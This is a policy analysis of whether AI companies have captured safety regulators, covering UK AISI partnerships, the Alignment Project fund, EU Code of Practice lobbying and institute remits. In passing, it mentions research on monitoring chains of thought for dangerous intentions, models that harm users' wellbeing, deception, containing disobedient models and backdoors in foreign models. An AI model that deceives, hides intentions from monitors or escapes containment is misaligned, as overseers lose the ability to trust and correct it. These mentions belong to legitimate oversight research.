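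One joint project concerns "chains of thought", the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. If this reasoning reflects how a model reached its answer, a monitor could read it for signs of dangerous intentions. Another project will estimate how AI may affect jobs. The researchers plan to simulate real work tasks, have experts score them, and sort them by features such as complexity.

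Isaac and Larter also list research on "socioaffective misalignment", in which a model follows its instructions correctly but still harms the user's wellbeing. This topic is not in AISI's announcement, though the announcement lists only the initial areas of research.

AISI has good reason to do this work with a developer, since outsiders would struggle to study the reasoning of a model they can't fully inspect. But a researcher who writes a paper with DeepMind's staff may have to judge the company's safeguards a few months later, and joint work builds relationships that can lead to cultural capture.

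The partnership also gives DeepMind some say over which questions AISI studies. Isaac and Larter write that earlier DeepMind research helped to define socioaffective misalignment, so at least part of that agenda came from the company. This isn't obviously self-serving, because the research looks for harm that chatbots do to their users, and a company that wanted to protect its products would be unlikely to choose that topic as a distraction. The study of jobs is more sensitive, because a forecast of heavy job losses could lead to rules or taxes that DeepMind would dislike.

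Neither announcement includes the text of the research memorandum or says whether DeepMind can review, delay or veto a joint paper. Neither says whether the AISI staff who work with the company will also test its models. Without those terms, outsiders cannot tell whether DeepMind has any control over the results.

### What came of the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements

The OpenAI memorandum produced no trials of the company's technology in DSIT for at least seven months. *UK OpenAI deal yields no trials after seven months* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the consultancy Valliance sent the department a freedom of information request asking when the public would start to benefit, which problems the government was prioritising, and how many projects had moved past the experimental stage. DSIT replied that it had "not undertaken any trials under the memorandum of understanding for OpenAI" (UKTN,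 *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU*, 2026).

Valliance's co-founder, Tarek Nseir, took this as evidence that the government was failing to deliver on its ambitions. His firm calls itself "AI-native" and would presumably benefit if the government adopted AI faster. UKTN also noted the opposite complaint, from people who want Britain to develop its own AI and think the government already favours large American companies.

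The reply is mildly reassuring about capture, because a department that has not tried a product under an agreement can't have become dependent on it through that agreement. But the reply covers only DSIT's own trials under the memorandum. Another department could have bought OpenAI's products separately. The reply also doesn't cover the memorandum's plans for infrastructure and for sharing information with AISI, neither of which would involve a trial.

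The Anthropic memorandum led to a concrete project to build an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website. Anthropic announced that DSIT had selected it to help build and pilot the assistant, which would first help people find work and training. The company said that the project built on the memorandum, and that it had been working with DSIT since the signing on how to bring AI into government services.

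The memorandum had described almost exactly this use of AI, and Anthropic had already been discussing such uses with DSIT when the department selected it. Those discussions could have given the company an informal advantage. Whether they mattered depends on how DSIT chose Anthropic, what it pays, and how easily it could move the assistant to another developer's model. Anthropic would have little hold over the government if DSIT could switch in a few weeks, but if the assistant worked only with Anthropic's models, ministers would have a strong reason to avoid a dispute with the company, including one over an AISI report.

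Even then, showing that Anthropic had captured AISI would require evidence that a favourable website contract had affected the institute, for instance that officials delayed a finding about Anthropic's models because of the assistant. None of these sources contains such evidence.

### The Alignment Project

AISI also runs the Alignment Project, a research fund to which AI companies contribute. It pays outside researchers to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. The fund began in July 2025 with over £15 million, and in February 2026 the government put the total at £27 million. Narayan, the AI minister, called it "a funding consortium" in an answer recorded by Parallel Parliament.

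The original backers included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, two Canadian public bodies, two British public research funders and several philanthropic organisations. OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government's AI Safety Institute and others joined in February, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

The contributions are only partly public. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and nearly half of the £12 million in new money. AWS supplied £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* adds that Anthropic would also supply computing resources. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives no figure for Microsoft and does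 not break down the rest of the total, so readers cannot calculate industry's overall contribution from it.

#### Who chooses the grants

The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI assessed each for relevance, feasibility, innovation, the team's ability and whether the results would be usable, then shortlisted 101. Its staff helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and 60 projects received funding.

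OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes the grant as a way to fund more of the projects that reviewers had already vetted, and denies that the grant influences how AISI selects them. The timing supports this. OpenAI joined the fund on the day AISI announced the winners, so it could hardly have shaped a call for proposals issued seven months earlier.

Anthropic and AWS had backed the fund from the start, so timing does not rule out their influence. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* also allows the "coalition partners" to consider paying for projects above the usual limit of £1 million, which suggests backers could have some say over the largest grants. This seems not to have mattered in the first round, since the 2025 grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

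AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends that projects last four to six months if AISI funds them directly, and six to 24 months for the programme in general. So the backers don't pool all their money for AISI to spend. If a company pays for particular grants, it matters whether it can decline one that a reviewer has approved.

The companies also have links to some of the fund's seven expert advisers, who AISI says "guide the direction and research focus" of the project. Sydney Levine is a research scientist at Google DeepMind, and Transformer noted that Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board. Most of the others are academics, and one runs a research organisation.

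According to *One Expert, Many Seats*, Kahl's (2026) essay on the governance of expert appointments, the government has told the House of Lords that these advisers have no role in choosing individual grants. They could still affect the results earlier, by helping to decide what the fund should look for. Kahl notes that AISI published the first call on the day it announced the board, so the advisers could have influenced that call only if they had been consulted beforehand.

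#### What the companies might get for their money

The grants pay for work outside AISI, so they don't supplement its testers' salaries. OpenAI's contribution is less than a tenth of the £66 million the institute receives each year from the government, so AISI could afford to lose it. The loss might still be embarrassing, and a director who hoped for another donation would have some reason to keep OpenAI happy.

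Companies do gain from alignment research, because they need to control their own products. A grant that produces a better method may save a developer some of the cost of finding one. This hardly harms the public, since people outside the companies would also be safer if the method worked.

Influence over the agenda would be harder to detect. A fund that depends on developers might favour research that helps them keep building and neglect research that could justify stopping them. The three first-round projects that AISI publicised give little sign of this. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying the incentives around AI systems, and physicists at Stanford want to make training more predictable. But three projects selected by AISI can't show the balance of all 60, and a proper test would compare the winning proposals with those that lost.

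The fund's future is also uncertain. In February the government said a second round would open in the summer, but AISI later announced in *The Alignment Project* that applications were closed and a similar programme was unlikely in 2026. AISI gave no reason in the notice, but said it expects to run other academic grant programmes, so the decision does not mean it is abandoning outside research.

The companies therefore have a channel through which they may have some influence on the direction of research. The published selection process gives no evidence that they changed which projects were selected, or that AISI treated a donor's models more leniently.

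### Mila and LawZero

Two other awards that have attracted attention involve organisations founded by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who has held several roles connected with AISI. Neither was a payment to an AI company, but they raise questions about how the government manages an expert's overlapping roles.

The larger award was a £720,000 contract with Mila, the AI research institute in Quebec. Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science, and AISI provides its secretariat. The department needed an organisation to hire the report's specialist writers, editors and designers. DSIT announced in *International Resource* (2025), an official notice published that April, that it would give Mila the work without competition.

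DSIT's main reason was that the writers had to answer to Bengio as chair. Ministers had appointed him directly, and his role included setting the report's final scope and choosing its writers. The department argued that only a contract with Bengio's own organisation could create the direct link it wanted between him and the staff. Mila had also helped deliver the two earlier editions. DSIT published the award in May, with an estimated end date of 31 March 2026.

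The argument is reasonable but somewhat circular, because no competitor could qualify once ministers had chosen Bengio and decided that his own institute should employ the writers. Another research organisation could presumably have employed writers who took instructions from him, though this might have involved more paperwork.

DSIT marked "Yes" when asked whether it had prepared a conflicts assessment. Kahl reports that when the House of Lords asked for the assessment or a summary, a minister replied that the Procurement Act requires only confirmation that an assessment exists. The minister did not say in the reply whether the government would publish a summary. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the department managed the conflict well.

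The other award came from the Alignment Project, which gave up to £697,756 over 21 months to LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, for a project he leads. That is roughly 1.5 times the average grant, if AISI divided the £27 million among 60 projects. LawZero is developing "Scientist AI", a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Its designers train the checker to have as little agency as possible, which they hope will reduce the risk of deception.

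Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. According to Kahl, a peer asked in the Lords in October 2026 about the board's role in funding decisions, its members' declared interests, any recusals and the size of LawZero's grant. The government gave the size of the grant, said the money covers staff costs and overheads, and said the board does not select grants. It did not answer the questions about declared interests or recusals.

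Kahl presents these as questions for the government, not as allegations against Bengio, which seems right. Separating advice from selection is a real safeguard, but it would be less effective if Bengio had helped set the fund's priorities before LawZero applied. The government has not said whether he did.

Even if he had, this would not be capture by AI companies, because Mila is a research institute, LawZero is a non-profit, and no source here suggests that a developer arranged either award. The cases are only indirectly relevant to capture, in that confirming that safeguards exist without describing them would also hide a conflict involving a developer.

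### Contractors in Brussels

A contractor's other clients can also create a conflict of interest for a public body. Critics complained that consultancies the European Commission hired to support work on the Code of Practice also served companies that the Code affects.

A consultancy in that position can influence the rules without writing any of them. If it summarises the comments that companies and campaigners send in, it can give some arguments more space than others, and the people drafting the text may never read the originals. If it only books rooms and keeps lists of participants, it has far less opportunity. The firm's commercial ties give its clients a possible channel of influence, but to show capture, one would need evidence that the firm's work moved the text towards what those clients wanted, such as a summary that left out objections they disliked.

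The AI Office's tenders for model evaluation carry a similar risk. A company that tests models for the Office may also sell testing to the models' developers, and it could lose that business if its official findings were harsh. The Office could reduce the risk by making bidders disclose their clients and by keeping the right to publish the results. It would also need enough technical staff to notice when a contractor's test was too easy.

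## Lobbying of the EU AI Office

The Commission invited AI companies to take part in drafting the Code of Practice, so they could reach the people writing it without a consultancy. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), EU legislators weakened most of the binding duties they had planned for general-purpose models during a 36-hour negotiation in December 2023, and left important protections for copyright and fundamental rights to a voluntary code. Whoever influenced the Code could therefore influence what the AI Act would mean in practice.

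### Thirteen experts and a thousand participants

The AI Office organised the drafting of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and gave legal advice, but thirteen outside experts wrote the text. According to *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024), the Office chose them partly for their independence, which included having no financial interests. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the four working groups, and one of his vice-chairs, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had helped to create the UK AISI.

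One group worked on transparency and copyright. The other three worked on systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The definition covers foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The experts assumed that the systemic risk part of the Code would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

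The opening plenary, held online on 30 September 2024, drew nearly 1,000 people from model providers, other businesses, campaign groups, universities and organisations of copyright holders. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, participants could comment during working group meetings or in writing within two weeks. The experts published their first draft in November 2024 and received 354 responses. They published a second draft on 19 December and a third on 11 March 2025. The Act set a deadline of 2 May, but the final text came out in July. An AI Office official blamed the delay on requests for longer consultations, Kroet reported in *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*.

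Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs in each drafting round. The first took place on 23 October 2024, before a draft existed. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) says providers had separate workshops because the Code was mainly addressed to them. The discussions followed the Chatham House rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The AI Office promised to give all plenary participants high-level minutes.

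### Unequal access

Corporate Europe Observatory wrote its April 2025 study with LobbyControl, a German group that also campaigns against corporate influence. The two groups interviewed people involved in the drafting, some of whom asked for anonymity, and obtained confidential lobby papers from Google and Microsoft.

Nearly 400 organisations were involved, by the study's count. Fifteen American companies made up almost half of the reported list for the provider workshops, which implies a list of just over thirty organisations. The other 350 or so could not attend these workshops. In the larger meetings, they submitted questions in advance through an online platform and voted on them, and officials normally considered the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute themselves or type comments, but they could react to speakers with emojis.

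Campaigners got a workshop of their own only after the third draft. The study cites Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a freedom of expression group, who said officials had told them only minor changes were still possible. Other sources said the promised minutes of the provider workshops never reached the other participants.

In January 2025 Google complained to the Commission that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Developers were outnumbered, but those that met the chairs in small workshops could explain their objections, answer the chairs' questions and suggest other wording. Campaigners' questions went to an online vote, and those ranked eleventh or lower got no answer.

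Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels (Kroet, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). His claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's announcement, which offered providers workshops in addition to the meetings open to everyone.

A better defence than Regnier's is that providers know which tests they can run and what records they keep, so the drafters needed their help to avoid writing rules that nobody could follow. According to the study, Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain said the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society at all. The drafters' need for help justifies separate meetings, but not withholding the minutes from the other participants, who could have answered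 the companies' arguments if they had known them.

The study shows that companies had better access than their critics. Its claim that they used this access to weaken the Code needs separate evidence, and the study predates the final text. The claim can be checked by comparing successive drafts.

### Discrimination and the list of systemic risks

The first draft required providers to treat large-scale discrimination and large-scale disinformation as systemic risks, according to Fortune's *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump* (2025). The second draft kept "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among five risks that every provider of an advanced model had to assess. It gave the widespread use of a model in automated decisions about people as one example. The experts also added a second list of risks, including threats to privacy, that providers only had to consider.

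Google and Microsoft asked in identical words, in papers they sent to member states, for discrimination to be moved to the weaker list. The experts made that change in the third draft. Providers would have to examine discrimination only if they could reasonably foresee it and it was specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

The match is close, and Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the companies had got what they wanted. The identical wording is good evidence that Google and Microsoft worked together, or that both copied from a trade association. It is weaker evidence that they influenced the drafters, who had a legal reason to make the same change. A much simpler program than a leading chatbot can discriminate against job applicants, so one can argue that this risk is not specific to the most advanced models. But the Act's definition expressly mentions fundamental rights.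 Lawmakers who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, that providers must assess risks to rights and democracy, and called the new reading "dangerous" and "undemocratic".

The experts partly reversed the change in the final text, but Google and Microsoft still got most of what they asked for. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025) specifies four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not on that list, but signatories must also look for other systemic risks, drawing on examples that include non-discrimination, privacy and democratic processes. A provider therefore has to consider discrimination, but could still conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind.

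However, providers did not all want the same list of risks. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, also objected to the selected risks in *EU AI Act*, its response to the third draft, as it had since the first draft. It wanted to focus on more immediate concerns.

### Testing by outsiders

The rules on independent testing became weaker and then stronger. The first draft required providers to arrange "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" by the AI Office or other suitable evaluators, as quoted in The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*.

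The second draft required outside assessment before release only if the provider could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or if the provider lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself. A provider that looked for a qualified assessor and found none could rely on its own tests.

Oliver and colleagues explained this change in a note beneath the measure. Providers had complained that there were too few evaluators, that outside assessment might be unnecessary and burdensome, and that the rule could become a system of prior approval. Other participants wanted stricter testing. The experts said they had tried to respond to both sides. But the new rule applied to fewer models, and the note shows that the providers' objections contributed to this.

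Industry wanted the rule on external assessment loosened further. The German parliament's lobby register contains an unsigned paper on the second draft, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, which argues that mandatory external assessments could expose intellectual property and create bottlenecks. The experts drafting the code nevertheless tightened the rule. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, thought the third draft's safeguards were much weaker overall than the first draft's, but welcomed changes that made it harder for providers to exempt themselves from external assessment. *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, reports that industry bodies still objected to "burdensome" external assessments.

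The Code's final text normally requires outside evaluation, and a company can no longer avoid it by having enough expertise in-house. The requirement does not apply if the model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model, or if the company searches early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and still fails to appoint any. Companies must give evaluators adequate time, for which the Code suggests at least 20 business days in most cases. Where appropriate, they must also provide the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. AISI and CAISI have to negotiate such terms with each company.

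The final Code did drop one protection for outside evaluators. The second draft would have let them report their results independently and guaranteed that the company would not retaliate by restricting their access to its models. The final appendix on outside evaluation contains neither promise, although evaluators must still be free from the company's control when they reach their conclusions. A firm that tests under the Code may therefore feel the same pressure as AISI to stay on good terms with the developer. This change is not among the requests in the lobby papers described here, so its cause is unknown.

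### What companies have to publish

Providers write a "model report" for the AI Office, which sets out how they assessed a model's risks and why they decided to release it. After the first draft, providers objected that publishing these reports was too burdensome and went beyond the Act. The drafters, Oliver and colleagues, wrote that they had "eased disclosure requirements" in response. The change let companies remove sensitive commercial information where publishing it would bring little benefit to society, and use a system card in place of a redacted report.

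The unsigned lobby paper still called these requirements excessive. The final text weakened them further. Providers need only publish summaries of their model reports and safety frameworks, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information without weighing its value to the public. If a model is as safe as a suitable reference model, they need not publish a summary of its report.

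This comes closer to capture than anything else in the Code. Companies had a way to influence the text, it changed in their favour, and the drafters have said they made the first change because companies objected. It is less clear whether the public lost by it. The AI Office still receives the full reports, so it can enforce the rules as before. The companies also had a fair legal point, since the Act requires providers to inform the Office about their risk assessments but not to publish them. The experts' job was to spell out the Act's duties, so they could not simply add a new one. But outside researchers lost information they need to judge both the companies and the AI Office.

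### Copyright, indicators and whistleblowers

Several other provisions also changed after the second draft.

| Provision | Second draft | Later text | Known industry demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance indicators | Attached to many measures, for example access for outside assessors within 30 days of a request | None in the third draft | The unsigned paper argued that they would distract companies from safety |
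| Datasets obtained from others | "Reasonable efforts" to assess whether they comply with copyright | Third draft: reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information | Google and Microsoft complained about having to prove compliance; the unsigned paper asked for "reasonable efforts" |
| Uses of a model that infringe copyright | A prohibition | Third draft: reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output | Companies opposed the copyright measures in general |
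| Whistleblowers | A separate commitment to protect them | Final text: not retaliating against them is one example of a healthy risk culture | None known |

Companies fought hardest over copyright. BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, called the copyright chapter "make or break". Someone from a non-profit who took part in the drafting told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry resisted outside testing far less than it resisted the copyright chapter.

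The second draft's heading for the measure on datasets already included the phrase "reasonable efforts", although the study presents the move to that wording as a concession in the third draft. The wording of the lobby paper's request for "reasonable efforts" may have come from the drafters. The switch from prohibiting infringing uses to reducing the risk of infringing output is a better example of a weaker rule.

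Some of the dropped indicators would have measured little except paperwork, such as the percentage of commitments for which a company had written down a procedure, with a target of 100%. But the one on access within 30 days would have given outsiders a definite standard to hold a company to. The experts had always described the indicators as preliminary, and in the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) they wrote that they had sharpened the reporting duties instead.

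### Signatures and political pressure

Because the Code is voluntary, companies could bargain with their signatures. Meta announced in February 2025, when only the second draft was available, that it would not sign. That June, the AI Office planned a workshop on the "benefits of signing the Code", according to an internal document seen by Euronews (2025). Officials who have to persuade companies to sign a text have a reason to consider those companies' objections to it. A civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the aim was to give providers "enough to get them to sign".

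In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) made a more serious allegation, that the Commission had held bilateral meetings with a few leading American companies and given them exclusive access to the latest text. If this is true, those companies could comment on wording that the other participants had not seen, after the public consultation had closed. Nemitz was a director at the Commission until that year, so he may well have had good sources, but he and Oueslati name none in the article.

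The companies had less bargaining power than they seemed to. A provider that refuses to sign the Code must still obey the Act and show by its own methods that it does so, a task that Nemitz and Oueslati say takes considerable effort. The Commission could also formally adopt the Code without the companies' signatures.

The US government was also pressing the Commission. In Paris that February, Vice-President JD Vance warned European countries against "tightening the screws" on US technology companies. In April, the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter objecting to the Code. The third draft had appeared on 11 March, after the speech but before the letter, so of the two, only the speech could have influenced it. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, told Fortune he thought American pressure had played some part.

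The Commission also had its own reasons to favour lighter rules. It had made competitiveness a priority and dropped a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI. After criticism from Meta and Google, Virkkunen promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". Companies had encouraged this policy change, but so had Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, whose 2024 report on the European economy criticised "onerous" regulation. Any of these pressures could have helped move discrimination to the weaker list. The changes to the publication rule are easier to attribute because the drafters gave a reason.

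### Who signed

Google, Meta and OpenAI had not decided whether to sign the Code the day after it came out, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players*. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that by 6 August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed and Google had committed to signing. Google warned that the Code might slow AI development in Europe. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained of "over-reach".

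Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. An AI Office official had told Kroet that spring that companies could not yet sign only some chapters, and that if this became possible, they would have to meet their remaining obligations "in a different way". For xAI, those are the duties on transparency and copyright.

Meta's refusal to sign is weak evidence that the experts did not simply write what the largest companies wanted, because Meta had announced its decision before it saw the third draft. The other companies' signatures do not prove that the experts did so, since a company may sign a demanding text to avoid alternatives that are more work.

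### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to EU digital laws, including the AI Act and data protection rules. The part on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It delays the duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in employment and law enforcement, until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. From December 2026, it also bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

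The delay does not cover the rules for general-purpose models. American officials had pressed for a pause in implementing the Act, and the heads of leading European companies had asked for one of two years, but the AI Office's powers over model providers still took effect on 2 August, six days after the omnibus. The companies whose models AISI and CAISI test therefore did not get the postponement that would have helped them most, although the delay for high-risk systems probably makes it easier to sell their models to European customers.

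The Commission's proposal would also move supervision of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model from national authorities to the AI Office. A single specialised office might be better able to match companies' technical expertise than 27 national authorities with a few experts each, but companies would then have only one regulator to win over.

#### The comparison with lobbying papers

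In *Article by article* (2026), Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the Commission's proposals with the lobbying positions of large technology companies and their associations. They concluded that the Commission had adopted key messages from Google, Microsoft and Meta, and appeared to be "bowing" to pressure.

They also reported that the digital industry's annual spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million in 2025, according to *Innovation or irrelevance* by SOMO, a Dutch research group that is critical of corporate power. These sums cover lobbying on every digital law, from advertising to app stores, and nobody has worked out how much was spent on lobbying the AI Office. They also don't measure whether the lobbying succeeded.

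According to SOMO, large technology companies also exert influence by funding think tanks, consultancies and groups that present themselves as the voice of small businesses. During the negotiations on the AI Act, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank with such funding, claimed that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Its parent organisation told SOMO that its funders do not determine its conclusions and that it has sometimes criticised them. Even if funders do not determine the conclusions, a company can pay for research by people who already agree with it, and officials then hear the same argument from several apparently separate sources.

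Similar wording in a law and a lobbying paper does not prove that one caused the other. Companies may repeat language that officials have used in public, as may have happened with "reasonable efforts". Companies and officials may also both have drawn on a third source, such as Draghi's report. An industry that asks for dozens of changes will see some of them happen by chance or for other reasons, so a fair comparison would have to count its failed requests too. If a company and consumer groups each succeeded with half of their demands, there would be little sign that the company had special influence.

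European companies, including Siemens, wanted changes as well. A demand that Google shared with European manufacturers may have succeeded because of the manufacturers.

The Commission's internal drafts would provide better evidence. If a provision changed a few days after a meeting with a company, and the new version had an unusual phrase or a mistake from that company's paper, coincidence would be unlikely. An official's note attributing the change to the company would be even stronger evidence, like the notes in which the Code's drafters attributed changes to providers.

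Proof of influence over the omnibus would not establish that anyone had captured the AI Office, because the European Parliament and the member states had to approve the law. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that Meta had met far-right members of the Parliament 38 times since the 2024 election, compared with once in the previous five-year term, and that the omnibus was a priority in those meetings. These members vote on laws but do not decide whether to open a case against Meta.

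### Enforcement since August 2026

No fine against a model provider under these powers is publicly known so far. This is very weak evidence for or against capture, because the AI Office gained the power to impose fines only a few months ago, and even a strict regulator would probably not have issued one yet. An official who suspects a breach first has to request documents, study them and perhaps test the model, and the provider has a right to reply before any fine.

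Requests for information are an earlier sign of activity, but the Office does not have to announce them, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether it is inactive or quietly collecting evidence. A large number of requests would not prove much either, since asking questions takes an agency little effort if it never acts on the answers.

Staff shortages could also explain a slow start. When the experts published the safety chapter in July 2025, they recommended expanding the Office's AI safety unit to 100 people, but it had just over 40 in 2026. They also warned that staff constantly faced urgent deadlines, so nobody had the job of following developments at the frontier. Companies benefit from an understaffed regulator, but this is capture only if they helped cause the shortage.

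Over the next year or two, the Office's enforcement of the Code will provide better evidence of industry influence. A signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach once it knows that its model was involved, and two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. If a company plainly missed such a deadline and the Office did nothing, the Office would have to explain why. It would also have to explain doing nothing about a provider that repeatedly claimed it could find no qualified evaluator. Unequal treatment would be stronger evidence, for example if the Office pursued Meta, which did not sign the Code, but overlooked the same violation by a signatory.

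Most of the documents needed for such comparisons will go to the AI Office in confidence. The public will usually see only the companies' summaries, and the publication rule, which providers helped to weaken, will sometimes allow companies to withhold those too.

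## Changes in the institutes' missions and in what they publish

The AI Office gets its duties from a law, so changing them takes the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. AISI and CAISI are easier to redirect. In 2025 a British minister and a US cabinet secretary each announced a new name and mission for their country's institute. A company that wanted different or fewer tests would have had to persuade only a few people.

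### The British change of February 2025

On 13 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to Meyer, the institute had until then mainly studied security risks, such as the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, and the possibility of people losing control of a superintelligent system. Sunak's government had also asked it to look at harm to society, including AI's potential to manipulate public opinion and to reinforce bias when transport or emergency services use it. The institute had invited grant applications on these topics.

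The government said the renamed institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would gain a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office. Kyle called the changes "the logical next step" and said they would help Britain "unleash AI and grow the economy". He also argued that a government's main job is to protect its citizens, and that the institute would help counter people who wanted to use AI against them. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said it had focused on security from the start.

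Hogarth was only partly right. Security was probably always the first priority, but an institute that offers grants for research on societal harm clearly has other priorities too.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told Meyer that the harms from bias, discrimination and privacy violations were well established, but that the government no longer appeared to prioritise bias and discrimination. It had promised to tackle these risks through the UK AISI, and he could not tell whether it still had a plan for them. Meyer asked the government who would now monitor bias, but had received no reply when his article came out.

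AI companies stood to benefit from the change, because a government laboratory's finding that a popular chatbot treated job applicants differently by race could support lawsuits or new rules. Discrimination was also the risk that Google and Microsoft wanted the drafters of the EU's Code of Practice to move to a weaker list. But nothing in Meyer's account suggests that a company asked Kyle to drop the subject. The government announced its memorandum with Anthropic at the same time, so it was clearly talking to a developer while it rewrote the remit, but the memorandum doesn't mention bias.

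Britain's wish to please Washington is a better explanation. Meyer thought the new mission was part of a British strategy to follow Donald Trump, who had rescinded Joe Biden's order on AI guardrails a few weeks before. In the week the mission changed, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, where Vice-President JD Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. The British promise to stay away from "freedom of speech" also fits, because four months later the Trump administration justified its own changes as an end to censorship.

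The institute's work has changed less than its critics feared. Meyer thought it no longer seemed to be studying loss of control, but it has since funded alignment research and tried to break the defences meant to contain a model that does not follow instructions. It has also kept some of its social research. The Indian Express lists the manipulation of human behaviour among the institute's main subjects and mentions a study in which the institute found that chatbots can shift people's political opinions. Its joint work with Google DeepMind covers jobs and users' wellbeing. The clear loss is testing for bias, and the public may well be worse off without it. On present evidence, though, the government dropped that testing for its own reasons.

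### The American change of June 2025

The U.S. Department of Commerce's June 2025 *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that CAISI would replace the US AI Safety Institute and serve as industry's "primary point of contact within the U.S. Government" for testing and joint research on commercial AI. Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards."

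Under the new mission, CAISI would help companies develop voluntary standards, sign voluntary agreements with them and test their models for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for backdoors in foreign models and track their adoption. Abroad, it would represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies".

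Observers disagreed about how much this changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a post for an advocacy group, described it as a continuation of the core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. Axios had reported that CAISI was likely to turn from safety to acceleration, but noted in May 2026 that it was still testing models. The government did, however, change its stated reasons for the testing.

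A single point of contact can be ordinary good administration. Without one, a developer with a worrying test result might have to call the Pentagon, the Energy Department and several intelligence agencies. But it also makes companies the centre's clients, and staff who spend their days helping them deal with the government may come to judge their own work by whether the companies are satisfied. The task of resisting foreign regulation serves companies even more directly, since it could require CAISI to argue against European rules that apply to the developers whose models it tests.

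OpenAI and Anthropic had sent the White House their requests about three months earlier, in their submissions on the AI Action Plan. OpenAI proposed that the Commerce Department give American developers a single point of contact with the federal government, perhaps by reworking the AI Safety Institute. Anthropic asked the government to keep the institute and build up its capacity to test both American and foreign models for national security risks. Lutnick's plan included all of this, but not the protection from state AI laws that OpenAI had wanted in return for cooperating, which a commerce secretary could not have granted by renaming the institute.

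The match is close, particularly on the point of contact, but as with the EU's Digital Omnibus, it doesn't show that the companies caused the change. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 2,664 comments that companies, campaigners, universities and others sent to federal agencies about AI. In the earlier research they review, on public comments in general, some studies found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules, while large computational studies found at best a weak link between what commenters asked for and what the rules contained.

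Tran and colleagues' results don't fit a simple story of capture either. In comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, and universities, governments and civil society groups supplied significantly more research and legal sources. If companies were using comments to overwhelm officials with technical material, their comments should have contained more evidence than other people's. However, the study doesn't cover what companies tell officials in meetings, and Lutnick did not say whose advice he had taken.

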